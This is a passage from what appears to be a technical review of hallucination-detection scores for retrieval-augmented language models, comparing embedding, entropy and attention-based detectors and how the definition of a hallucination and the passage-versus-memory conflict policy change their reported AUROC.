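Most of the signal, however, came from the angle to the question. Hallucinated and valid answers differed by 1.39 to 1.62 standard deviations in their angle to the question, but by only 0.38 to 0.45 in their angle to the passage. They differed by 0.92 to 1.28 on the index, so with every encoder, dividing by the passage angle separated them less well than using the question angle alone. The index is therefore a weak measure of whether an answer uses the passage, especially on a dataset where the wrong answers are longer and may repeat more of the question. Length doesn't fully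 explain the result, because the index still worked within the short, medium and long groups, but those groups are broad and don't remove the difference in authorship.

A follow-up by the same researcher makes the HaluEval result harder to interpret. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity between question and answer, compared with an average of 0.805 for the index. It also reports that the *correct* answer is closer to the question in 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs, the opposite of semantic laziness. One of the tables contains an error. The follow-up's results for the encoder MiniLM are identical to the first paper's averages over all five encoders, and its results for sentence-t5 are identical to the first paper's results for MiniLM.

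The follow-up has a more useful test, in which one person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory. The person's wrong answers were similar in length to the correct ones. The correct answer was closer to the question in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. An entailment model scored 57.5%. Differences in length and form are a more likely explanation for the much higher HaluEval figures than the one Marín gives, which is that HaluEval's wrong answers carry traces of the instruction to write something false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote wrong answers to the same 212 questions under such an instruction, and they were about as hard to detect as the human ones (73% to 76%).

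Detection also depended on the kind of mistake. The detection rate was 88% in subjects where wrong answers tended to describe a different mechanism, such as protein folding instead of gene editing, and 57% in subjects where they tended to keep a standard template and change the details. A wrong opening year is the second kind of mistake. On TruthfulQA, where true and false answers to a question concern the same topic, the Semantic Grounding Index had an AUROC of 0.478. The index measures whether an answer shares the passage's topic more than whether it agrees with the passage.

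### Comparing whole distributions of tokens

A sentence embedding compresses an answer into one vector. Oblovatny and colleagues instead compare all the answer's token vectors with all the prompt's, using the vectors that attention heads produce inside the answering model. This keeps information that averaging the vectors would lose, but it requires access to the model.

Like LUMINA, they use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), but they apply it to these token vectors instead of to next-token predictions. A function $k$ gives the similarity of two token vectors, from 1 for identical vectors down towards 0 for distant ones. If $x$ and $x'$ are prompt tokens and $y$ and $y'$ are answer tokens, then

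$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within the prompt and within the answer. The last term, which is subtracted, is twice the average similarity between them. If these averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.3. The result is zero when the prompt and answer embeddings have the same distribution.

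To convert this statistic into a score, the method recalculates it 2,048 times with random weights on the tokens, to estimate how large it would tend to be if the prompt and answer came from one distribution. Nearby tokens get related weights because neighbouring words are not independent. The proportion of these recalculated values that are at least as large as the original is the $p$-value, and the head's score is one minus the $p$-value. The final score is the average of up to six heads' scores, with the heads chosen using labeled examples.

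The table compares its AUROC with that of maximum token entropy. The RAGTruth column covers only the question-answering part.

| Model | Score | SQuAD | CoQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | MMD | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-7B | MMD | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMD | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
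| | Maximum entropy | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

MMD did very well on SQuAD for two of the models, but on RAGTruth it was about as good as maximum entropy. On summaries from the XSum news dataset, it reached only 0.55 to 0.60. (The main table gives much higher figures for XSum, but that column repeats the SQuAD results for every method, so the lower figures from the paper's additional experiments are more credible.)

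The $p$-value may also make the risk score depend on answer length. A statistical test detects a given difference more easily in a larger sample, so a longer answer can get a higher risk score even if its tokens differ from the prompt's by the same amount. Length cannot explain much of the score's performance on SQuAD, because the raw MMD value had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.92 without the $p$-value. But it could explain some of the gain on RAGTruth, where longer answers contain more hallucinations and using the $p$-value raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.56 to 0.65 for Llama-2-13B.

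The choice of attention heads matters even more. Oblovatny and colleagues tried choosing them with general entailment datasets, which would mean developers didn't have to label hallucinations. For Llama-2-13B on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.94 when one such dataset was used to choose the heads and 0.43 when another was used. A developer would still need some labeled answers from the intended task to find out which choice worked.

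## Which answers count as hallucinations when passage and memory disagree

Before developers can label answers to test a score, they have to decide what counts as an error. If the town guide wrongly gives 1910 and the model correctly answers "1902", some researchers would call that answer a hallucination and others would not. The definition developers choose can determine whether a score looks excellent or useless.

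### From unsupported text to false statements

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation. In 2019, researchers used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence, an error they could provoke by altering the input. In 2020, researchers working on summarization extended it to anything in a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true.

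Researchers then divided unsupported text into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it, although they may be true. The answer 1902 is an intrinsic hallucination if the passage is the town guide and an extrinsic one if the passage is the page about roof repairs. RAGTruth makes much the same distinction with its labels "conflict" and "baseless".

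As models became able to answer questions without a source, the meaning shifted again. Many papers now use "hallucination" for a fluent statement that is false about the world, often without specifying their standard for truth. The meaning of "extrinsic" has changed too. HalluLens, a 2025 set of benchmarks, uses it for errors judged against the model's training data.

Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, gives a RAG example in which the passage contains the Eiffel Tower's height and completion date but not its location. An answer that places the tower in Paris is true but extrinsic, because the passage doesn't support it, whereas one that dates its completion to 1850 is intrinsic, because it contradicts the passage. For academic search, Tay prefers answers that are faithful even to a mistaken source, because readers can check the citation. Fadeeva and colleagues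 argue instead that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the passage omits it, and that false claims matter more than unsupported ones in fact-checking. Tay's position suits someone checking citations, who needs to know what the source states, while Fadeeva and colleagues' position suits someone writing a history, who needs the correct date.

People can also disagree about what a passage supports. Tay gave Google's NotebookLM a source stating that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, and asked whether Lee was born after 2 January 1959. The answer has to be no, but NotebookLM failed, while GPT-4o passed. A strict evaluator could call "no" extrinsic, because it depends on the unstated fact that nobody takes office before being born.

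### A reference world, a view and a policy

Liu and colleagues try to cover all these uses with one definition with adjustable parts. The **reference world** $W$ is whatever the evaluator uses to decide what is true, such as a source document, a database or the position on a chessboard. Formally, it consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible interaction histories, and rules for which combinations are allowed. The **view** $V(W,x)$ is the part of that world available to the model for input $x$. The **conflict policy** $P$ determines which source prevails when two disagree.

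Together these give a truth function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which classifies any single claim $c$ as true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, then

$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \text{some } c \in C(y) \text{ has } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

One false claim is enough, however many true ones accompany it.

In their opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers who choose different reference worlds, in the definition's sense, might disagree about whether this is a hallucination. A summarization researcher might say it is because it contradicts the passage, while someone working on open-domain question answering might say it isn't because it is true.

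In a second example, the user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The retrieved document describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup*, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues choose to let retrieved documents override both the model's internal knowledge and the user's premise. Under this policy, the claims about the capital are false, so the answer is a hallucination. The population claim is only unknown, because no document gives a figure.

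The example also shows a weakness. If the policy favored the user's premise, as in a storytelling game, Freedonia would count as real, but no source would name its capital. "Freedstadt" would then be unknown instead of false, so the answer would not count as a hallucination even though the model had invented every detail.

Extrinsic hallucinations raise the same problem. If the passage doesn't address a claim and nothing contradicts it, the claim is labeled unknown, and the condition does not count it as a hallucination. An evaluator can fix this by adding a rule that anything missing from the passage is false. Liu and colleagues include such a rule in their summarization example. Without one, the definition excludes much of what RAGTruth's annotators marked, even though it is meant to cover earlier definitions.

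The formula also does not fully match the explanation that accompanies it. Liu and colleagues describe hallucination as inaccurate *internal* modeling of the world. They separate it from errors of incentive, in which training has rewarded a model for sounding confident when it is unsure. But the formula tests only the claims in the output, so a false "1921" meets the condition whether the model learned the wrong year or guessed.

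### The museum question under three policies

Suppose again that the museum opened in 1902 and the guide gives 1910. One possible policy treats 1910 as correct because it matches the passage, another treats 1902 as correct because it is true, and a third requires the model to flag the conflict without choosing a date.

| Answer | Passage wins | World wins | Flag the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1902" | Hallucination | Correct | Unknown |
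| "1910" | Correct | Hallucination | Unknown |
| "1921" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "The guide gives 1910" | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The answers "1902" and "1910" swap labels between the first two policies. "1921" is wrong under all three because both sources contradict it. The last answer doesn't count as a hallucination under any of them because it is a claim about the guide, although it may not satisfy a user who wants to know when the museum opened.

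Under the third policy, an answer of just "1902" doesn't follow the instruction to flag the conflict, but it is not a hallucination under the formula. An evaluator who wants to penalize it needs another rule, such as treating an unqualified answer as implying that the sources agree, which is false here.

If the guide were right, the first two columns would be identical. The policy therefore matters most on datasets with many false passages. Soudani and colleagues avoid the issue in their axioms by assuming that passages are true.

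### Objections to a single definition

Some researchers regard hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration. On this view, some errors are inevitable after a model's initial training, and later training encourages the model to state them confidently because it grades answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for "I don't know". Liu and colleagues reply with the example of a software agent whose picture of a web page lacks the "Submit" button. Better calibration might lead the agent to report that it is unsure, but it would still fail the task. However, an agent that only reports doubt makes no false claim and so does not hallucinate under their own condition, which means the example supports much of the view they are arguing against.

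Another objection is that hallucination is a problem of access to information, so better retrieval would solve it. Liu and colleagues agree that retrieval helps, since it enlarges the model's view of the reference world. But a model can misread a good passage or resolve a conflict badly. Retrieval also does little for questions that require inference, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. Experiments on knowledge conflicts support this reply, because models with the relevant passage in the prompt still differed widely in which source they followed.

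A more practical objection is that summarization, question answering and software agents need different remedies, so a shared definition adds little. Liu and colleagues answer that a common structure explains why a remedy works in one setting and not in another. For example, retrieval helps when the reference world consists of documents but barely helps when it is the state of a running program. They do not test this explanation. A stronger reason to state the reference world and policy is that readers can then tell whether two results are comparable. A model can become more faithful in summaries and less accurate about the world, and a single "hallucination rate" would hide one of these changes.

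The definition still leaves difficult choices to the evaluator. Nobody has a complete record of real-world facts, so Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded source with a fixed version, such as a Wikipedia snapshot. The evaluator then measures agreement with that source instead of absolute truth. Constructed settings such as chess avoid this difficulty. Software can use the position and the rules to check, without human judgment, a claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move.

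### How the policy changes a score's AUROC

An idealized case shows how much the policy can matter. Suppose the passage always contradicts the model's internal knowledge, one of the two is right, and the model follows the passage half the time, whether or not the passage is right. Passage similarity is 1 if the answer matches the passage and 0 otherwise, and the detector assigns higher risk to answers with lower similarity.

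If the passage wins, every mismatch is an error and the AUROC is 1. If the world wins, let $a$ be the share of passages that are right. Among wrong answers, a share $a$ depart from the passage. Among right answers, the share is $1-a$. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is half of one plus the difference between these shares:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + a - (1-a)\big] = a.$$

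The same similarity score has an AUROC of 0.9 if 90% of the passages are right, 0.5 if 50% are, and 0.2 if 20% are.

The choice of policy also affects entropy-type scores. If every passage gives a false year and each answer gives either that year or the true one, every answer gets opposite labels under the two policies. Any score with an AUROC of 0.80 under one policy then has an AUROC of 0.20 under the other. Experiments that alter facts in documents can come close to this case.

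The table below lists the labels used in some of the main experiments on these scores, and the policy each set of labels most resembles.

| Experiment | What made an answer bad | Closest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Soudani and colleagues | It did not match the reference answer | World wins |
| Ansari and Agrahari | A judge model, or RAGTruth's annotators, found it unsupported | Passage wins, and silence counts as an error |
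| *INTRYGUE* | RAGTruth's annotators, or GPT-4o on other datasets, marked a hallucination | Passage wins |
| Sinha | It was unfaithful to the documents, with swapped and deliberately wrong answers included | Passage wins |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | It was false, with a separate label for faithfulness | World wins |
| Wu and colleagues | It did not match the unaltered fact | World wins |
| Zhou and colleagues | It did not match the correct answer, even if a misleading passage supported it | World wins |

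A score may do well in one of these experiments and badly in another because the researchers counted different answers as errors, rather than because the score became less reliable. Ansari and Agrahari's reversal is an example. If the prompt contains only the roof page and the model correctly answers "1902" from internal knowledge, the answer is an error under their labels but not under Soudani and colleagues'.

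Labelers also disagree when they share a definition. Three members of the *INTRYGUE* team labeled 100 answers to questions from CoQA, and pairs of them agreed 78% to 83% of the time. The researchers then tested GPT-4o on the answers that all three had labeled the same way, and it matched them 81% of the time on average. They present this as close to human agreement, but the comparison favors GPT-4o because those answers were the easiest to agree on.

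Such disagreements had a modest effect on AUROC. *INTRYGUE* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to relabel 703 answers from one model, and 91% of the labels stayed the same. The AUROC of average token entropy fell from 0.75 to 0.73, and the largest change in AUROC among the six scores compared was 0.04. By contrast, changing the policy in the idealized case above could lower an AUROC from 1 to 0.2.

### Detectors with agreeing, contradicting and missing passages

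Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, argue that nobody can properly define or detect hallucinations without separating knowledge in the passage from knowledge in the model's memory. They tried to exclude memory from their own dataset by using Wikipedia statements whose supporting references date from after 23 May 2024, too late for the training data of the four models they used. About half of the 4,623 questions came with a passage containing the answer, and the rest came with similar passages that lacked it. If the model has no answer in memory, evaluators do not need a policy for conflicts between memory and passage. The filter is imperfect because a new reference can support an old fact.

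RAGognizer, a detector trained on this dataset, is a small network that reads the vectors in a model's middle layer and estimates whether each token is hallucinated. The training also adjusts the language model itself so that these vectors separate supported from unsupported text more clearly.

Ridder and colleagues tested detectors on PopQA questions with a passage that agreed with the model's internal knowledge, a passage that contradicted it, or no passage. They assumed that models had learned the contents of the most popular Wikipedia articles. The table gives the AUROC of seven detectors.

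| Detector | Passage agrees | Passage contradicts | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck (checks support) | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa (entailment model) | 0.974 | 0.934 | 0.635 |
| LettuceDetect (trained on RAGTruth) | 0.966 | 0.935 | 0.309 |
| RAGognizer | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.693 |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.723 |
| Perplexity | 0.813 | 0.827 | 0.618 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.656 | 0.702 | 0.616 |

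The high scores in the middle column indicate that answers were labeled by whether they agree with the passage. MiniCheck only tests whether a document supports a statement, so it could not reach 0.954 if most of the supported answers counted as errors. The results for contradicting passages therefore show how well detectors find answers that are unfaithful to the passage. They do not show how detectors would perform on false passages if answers were labeled by whether they are true.

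HallucinationProbes, a classifier that reads Llama-3.1-8B's internal vectors, fits this interpretation. Ridder and colleagues say its training treats internal knowledge as the main reference. It lost about 12 points when the passage contradicted that knowledge, while the four detectors above it in the table lost 2 to 4 points. With no passage, it was the best of the detectors they tested.

Perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. The difference for semantic entropy is probably within the margin of error, because Ridder and colleagues tested multi-sample methods on only 100 prompts per category. The gap between these scores and the detectors that read the passage is larger. MiniCheck was ahead of semantic entropy by 0.25 with a contradicting passage and by only 0.07 with no passage. Perplexity might do better with probabilities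 from the model that wrote the answers, since the ones used here came from Qwen3-4B as a stand-in.

Every detector got worse without a passage, but removing the passage both took away the text the detectors could check against and meant that the labels could no longer concern faithfulness. LettuceDetect's score of 0.309 means that it tended to rank correct answers as riskier than incorrect ones. That is a poor result for a fact-checker, but its developers trained it to find unsupported text, and all text is unsupported when there is no passage.

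### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

The classifications so far depend on how an answer relates to a source. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) instead sort errors by the state of the model. They define a hallucination as a factually incorrect output, whether or not it matches the passage, and classify each one by whether the model had learned the right answer and how certain it was of the wrong one.

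| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has learned the answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model has not learned it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They tested models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions without giving them passages, and later added a 27-billion-parameter model. They collected six answers to each question and counted a model as knowing the answer if all six matched the reference, and as not knowing it if none did. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between. On Natural Questions, the models knew the answers to about a third of the questions.

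They then asked the known questions again with different wording around them. Even harmless changes caused errors on 3.7% to 13.9% of these questions. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox" when the question followed an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

To check that the model had learned the answers to the known questions, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to push its output towards true answers. Steering cannot supply a fact the model never learned. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The difference supports the classification, although most errors in both groups remained.

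For certainty, they used the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. They placed the boundary between certain and uncertain at

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big[\,\#(\text{errors with certainty above } t) + \#(\text{correct answers with certainty below } t)\,\big],$$

using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were above the boundary. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, about 9% of known questions produced an error and about 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, so confident errors affected somewhere near 4% of known questions.

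Unless the score separates right from wrong answers perfectly, some errors will exceed any confidence threshold, so the existence of confident errors does not show that they are a separate kind. Simhi and colleagues offer better evidence by comparing errors under different prompts. For Mistral-7B, the sets of confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, whereas random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 14%. Confident errors therefore tend to recur on the same questions, but this may be only because confident answers, right or wrong, tend to stay the same when the prompt changes.

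They also found that methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did well on errors overall but poorly on confident errors. This follows almost directly from how they selected the confident errors, but it is still a useful warning for developers, because a good average can hide a group of errors that the method hardly reduces. Classifiers that use the model's internal vectors had a much smaller gap between overall and confident errors.

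Simhi and colleagues leave questions with passages to future work, and the museum example shows why the extension is not simple. Suppose a model has the correct answer, 1902, in memory, but is given the guide and confidently answers 1910. If answers are judged against the facts, this is certainty misalignment. If they are judged against the passage, 1910 is correct, and a confident "1902" would be the hallucination even though it matches the model's memory. An evaluator has to decide how to settle such conflicts before the knowledge and certainty categories have a clear meaning.

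### Should uncertainty be part of the definition?

The *HACK* classification uses certainty to distinguish kinds of hallucination, not to decide whether an answer is one. Other researchers include uncertainty in their definitions. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, limit "confabulation" to arbitrary errors. *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes confabulations as hallucinations that are both arbitrary and inconsistent with the meaning of the context. Sinha uses the word for invented statements that depart from the source, whether or not they are arbitrary. If the guide leads all ten samples to give 1910, the answer is a confabulation in Zhou and colleagues' broader sense but not in any of the other three.

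The best argument for including uncertainty in the definition is that arbitrary and stable errors need different remedies. If a model's sampled answers give several different years, the system can decline to answer or retrieve another passage. If an incorrect guide leads the model to answer 1910 every time, only a better source or an independent check will help. A narrow definition also lets Farquhar and colleagues state which errors semantic entropy should find without implying that it finds all of them.

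A definition of hallucination that includes uncertainty makes it hard to test an uncertainty score fairly. If only arbitrary errors count, the test leaves out the confident errors that semantic entropy misses, so semantic entropy's AUROC improves without any change in the method. This doesn't help the user, because a wrong year is just as harmful whether or not the model was confident in it.

The boundary between kinds of error also depends on the score, the threshold and the model. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues classified 42% of the errors on known questions as confident by the probability gap between the top two tokens, but 20% by semantic entropy. About a fifth of Mistral's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about a fifth had one of at least 0.9. The same answer could therefore be classified as a different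 kind of error even though its relation to the passage and to the world had not changed.

Treating uncertainty as evidence of hallucination avoids these problems, because a researcher can then measure how often that evidence is wrong. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) did this for 2,000 RAG answers. When token entropy was below 0.6, judges considered 94% of the answers factually grounded. Above 1.8, 72% were hallucinations. The remaining 6% and 28% are the most useful results for anyone setting a threshold, and the 6% would disappear if low entropy exempted an answer from being a hallucination. The term "factually grounded" doesn't make clear how judges treated answers when passage and memory disagreed. This matters because the researchers inspected 100 high-entropy failures and found that in 67 of them the top passage was on the right topic but factually contradictory.

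The case for including uncertainty in the definition is stronger when the model expresses it in words. "It opened in 1902" and "it probably opened in 1902" are different claims, and Liu and colleagues advise evaluators not to merge them. Their definition leaves out "probably" but would include a statement such as "70% likely". A single opening year cannot refute that statement, so an evaluator would have to check whether about 70% of many such claims were true.

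It is more informative to label unqualified answers first, under a stated policy, and then record how much the samples varied. A false "1910" that appears in all ten samples would then count as a stable hallucination and as a miss for semantic entropy.

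## How evaluators have chosen between the scores

After deciding what counts as an error, a developer still has to choose a score that detects it. Entropy-type scores miss errors that a model repeats consistently, and passage similarity penalizes true answers that the passage doesn't mention. Several research groups have therefore looked for rules for choosing a score case by case, instead of using one score for every answer.

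### FRANQ: a different score for each source

A claim in an answer can come from the passage or from the model's internal knowledge, and it can be false either way. Fadeeva and colleagues built a method called FRANQ that estimates how likely a claim $c$ is to follow from the retrieved text, and then scores each possibility separately:

$$P(c \text{ true}) = P(\text{faithful})\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{faithful}) + \big(1 - P(\text{faithful})\big)\,P(\text{true} \mid \text{unfaithful}).$$

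This is the standard rule for dividing a probability into cases, so it is exact if its three parts are exact, but FRANQ has to estimate all three. It uses AlignScore, the model that rates whether evidence supports a claim, to estimate the probability that the claim is faithful.

The method for the other two estimates depends on the length of the answer. For long answers, GPT-4o splits the text into individual claims. The faithful branch uses the probability of the claim's tokens given the question and the passages. The unfaithful branch uses the probability of the same tokens with the passages removed from the prompt, a score that Fadeeva and colleagues call Parametric Knowledge. To compute it, the model rescores the existing answer instead of writing a new one. For short answers, the faithful branch uses semantic entropy and the unfaithful branch uses the sum of eigenvalues.

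These scores run on different scales, and most are not probabilities that a claim is true. FRANQ converts them to such probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits labeled examples with a step function that never decreases as the model's confidence increases. The main version fits one function to faithful claims and another to unfaithful ones.

The next table applies the formula to the museum question, with invented estimates.

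| Passage and answer | Chance of being faithful | Chance true if faithful | Chance true if unfaithful | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof repairs, 1902 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Town guide, 1910 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Town guide, 1921 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the score is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.81. Passage similarity alone would have flagged this answer. But if the museum opened in 1902, the second row's score is a mistake, because FRANQ rates the false 1910 above the true 1902. FRANQ can avoid this mistake only if its faithful branch can detect a bad passage.

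To test this, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half the retrieved passages and replaced semantic entropy in the faithful branch with Parametric Knowledge. In the table, that replacement would lower the score for 1910 from 0.87 to 0.20, which is right if the guide is wrong. But if the guide is right and the model's memory is out of date, the low score would cause a correct answer to be rejected. A developer would need to know in advance which case is more common.

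### Claims labeled for both faithfulness and truth

To test FRANQ on long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues needed claims labeled for both truth and faithfulness. They took the 44 RAGTruth questions with the most hallucinated claims and added 32 technical how-to questions written by GPT-4. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question from three Wikipedia passages. A version of GPT-4o with web search labeled the claims, and manual rechecking raised the accuracy of the labels on Llama 3B's claims from 78% to 91%. Two people who labeled the same 100 claims agreed on truth 87% of the time and on faithfulness 78%.

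Of Llama 3B's 1,782 claims, 91.0% were true but only 37.3% were faithful to the passages, so most unsupported claims were true. This mix is partly artificial, because the prompt called for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from the models' own knowledge. Ordinary RAG prompts usually favor claims from the passages.

On Llama 3B's claims, AlignScore and Parametric Knowledge switched order when the label changed from faithfulness to truth. For finding unfaithful claims, AlignScore had an AUROC of 0.856, while Parametric Knowledge had 0.273, far worse than guessing. When the label was truth and only the unfaithful claims were scored, Parametric Knowledge had the highest AUROC at 0.667 and AlignScore had 0.477. A claim to which the model assigns a high probability without the passage is more likely to have come from memory, and also more likely to be true.

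Fadeeva and colleagues compared methods mainly by PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flagged claims that are false as the threshold for flagging loosens. Ranking claims at random gives a PR-AUC about equal to the proportion of false claims, which here is 0.05 to 0.06 for long answers. The table compares FRANQ's main version with the best single score for each model.

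| Model | Long answers, best single score | Long answers, FRANQ | Short answers, best single score | Short answers, FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.117 | 0.140 | 0.629 | 0.631 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.162 | 0.173 | 0.702 | 0.711 |
| Llama 8B | 0.102 | 0.081 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Gemma (4B long, 12B short) | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0.467 | 0.496 |

On short answers, FRANQ ranked first for every model when results were averaged over four question sets, but its lead was smaller than 0.01 for three of them. For Llama 3B, its average AUROC was 0.802, compared with about 0.792 for either of its two sampling scores alone. The practical argument for FRANQ is stronger than these margins suggest, because the best single score on long answers was different for each of the four models, and a developer would not know which to pick.

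The results are unstable on long answers. A second version of FRANQ, which fits its step functions to all claims together, had the highest PR-AUC of any method on Gemma (0.150) and the lowest on Llama 8B (0.043). The test sets for those two models had 500 claims each, of which only 25 to 30 were false, so a few claims could produce differences this large. On Llama 8B, maximum token entropy had a higher PR-AUC than all three FRANQ versions, which contradicts the caption's claim that a FRANQ version performed best in every setting.

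On short answers with the corrupted passages, FRANQ reached 0.813 and Parametric Knowledge alone reached 0.801. Most of FRANQ's resistance to false passages therefore seems to come from running the model without them.

### Choosing by type of error

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, choose a score according to the kind of error a developer expects. They call an error extrinsic if the model does not account for the limits of what it learned in training, and intrinsic if the answer contradicts the input or invents information missing from it. These definitions differ from RAGTruth's distinction between conflicts and baseless additions. They tested for extrinsic errors with questions about Wikipedia facts and about things that do not exist, and for intrinsic errors with passages that lack the answer, contradict known facts or contradict themselves.

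Across six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, semantic entropy was best at detecting extrinsic errors but poor at detecting intrinsic ones. Hajji and colleagues explain that a model without the relevant knowledge guesses differently each time, whereas a contradictory passage tends to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. For Qwen2.5-7B on self-contradicting passages, the AUROC was 0.469 for semantic entropy, 0.504 for perplexity, 0.709 for an existing attention-based score called RAUQ, and 0.722 for the researchers' best variant of RAUQ.

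RAUQ gives each answer token a confidence that depends partly on the token before it:

$$c_t = \alpha\,p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the token's probability, $a_t$ is an attention weight and $\alpha$ sets the balance. A layer's score is the average of $-\log c_t$, and the answer's score is the highest layer score. In the original method, $a_t$ is one selected head's attention to the previous token. In the variant, it is the average attention over all input tokens, which Hajji and colleagues interpret as a measure of how much the model relies on the passage.

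That interpretation is doubtful. A head's attention weights sum to one, so their average over a 200-token input cannot exceed 0.005. Even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the smallest value tested, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.09 of its confidence from that probability and at most 0.0045 from attention. The variant is then close to the logarithm of perplexity, plus a constant of 2.30 for every token whose confidence includes the factor $\alpha$. If the first token's confidence is simply its probability, the constant adds nothing to the average for a one-token answer and 2.07 to the average for a ten-token answer. Answer length may therefore account for some of the variant's success. An effect of length would also explain why averaging over all earlier tokens gave almost the same results as averaging over the input alone.

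The rule is still plausible, since other experiments have found low entropy on errors caused by passages. It is harder to apply in RAG than on separate benchmarks, because the same system can make both types of error and the developer doesn't know which type will come next.

### Choosing by the change when the passage is removed

Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the effect of the passage as the score. Their method, CRUX, samples ten answers with the passage and ten without it, and takes the difference in semantic entropy:

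$$\Delta H = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}.$$

A large positive value means the passage settled the question. A value near zero could mean the model already knew the answer or failed to use the passage. To tell these cases apart, CRUX pools all 20 answers and measures how much they differ on average. A small neural network, trained on labeled answers, turns the two numbers into a confidence between 0 and 1.

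The pooled measure resolves that ambiguity but leaves another. The table shows both numbers for the museum question. Two answers count as dissimilar (1) if they give different years and similar (0) otherwise.

| Ten answers without the guide | Ten answers with the guide | $\Delta H$ (nats) | Pooled dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1902 | All 1902 | 0 | 0 |
| Five 1902, five 1910 | Five 1902, five 1910 | 0 | 0.53 |
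| All 1902 | All 1910 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Ten different years, including 1910 | All 1910 | 2.30 | 0.71 |

The second and third rows get identical values, even though the guide had no effect in one and changed every answer in the other. CRUX would give both the same confidence, but a developer checking faithfulness would trust only the case where the answers changed. Knowledge conflicts are therefore a weak point of the method.

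The published tests rarely expose it, because Yuan and colleagues kept only questions that the supplied text answers. With Llama-3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on five question sets, CRUX always had a higher AUROC than all six alternatives, leading the best of them by 0.0004 to 0.117. The change in entropy alone scored below the best alternative in eight of the ten combinations of model and question set. The alternatives all measured agreement among samples, and none was semantic entropy computed with the passage, so the tests cannot show whether the change in entropy works better than that entropy alone. CRUX was also trained on labeled answers, while the alternatives had no training.

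### Choosing by the usefulness of each passage

Instead of examining the answer, a score can predict whether the passages are likely to lead the model to a correct one. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, trained a small model to do this. For each training question, the answering model received one passage at a time. The passage's utility was

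$$v = \frac{a + e}{2},$$

where $a$ is 1 if a judge model called the answer correct and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is an entailment model's estimate of how well the passage supports the answer. The small model learned to rank more useful passages above less useful ones and to predict whether the answer would be correct. In use, it scores every retrieved passage, and the highest score becomes the confidence in the answer.

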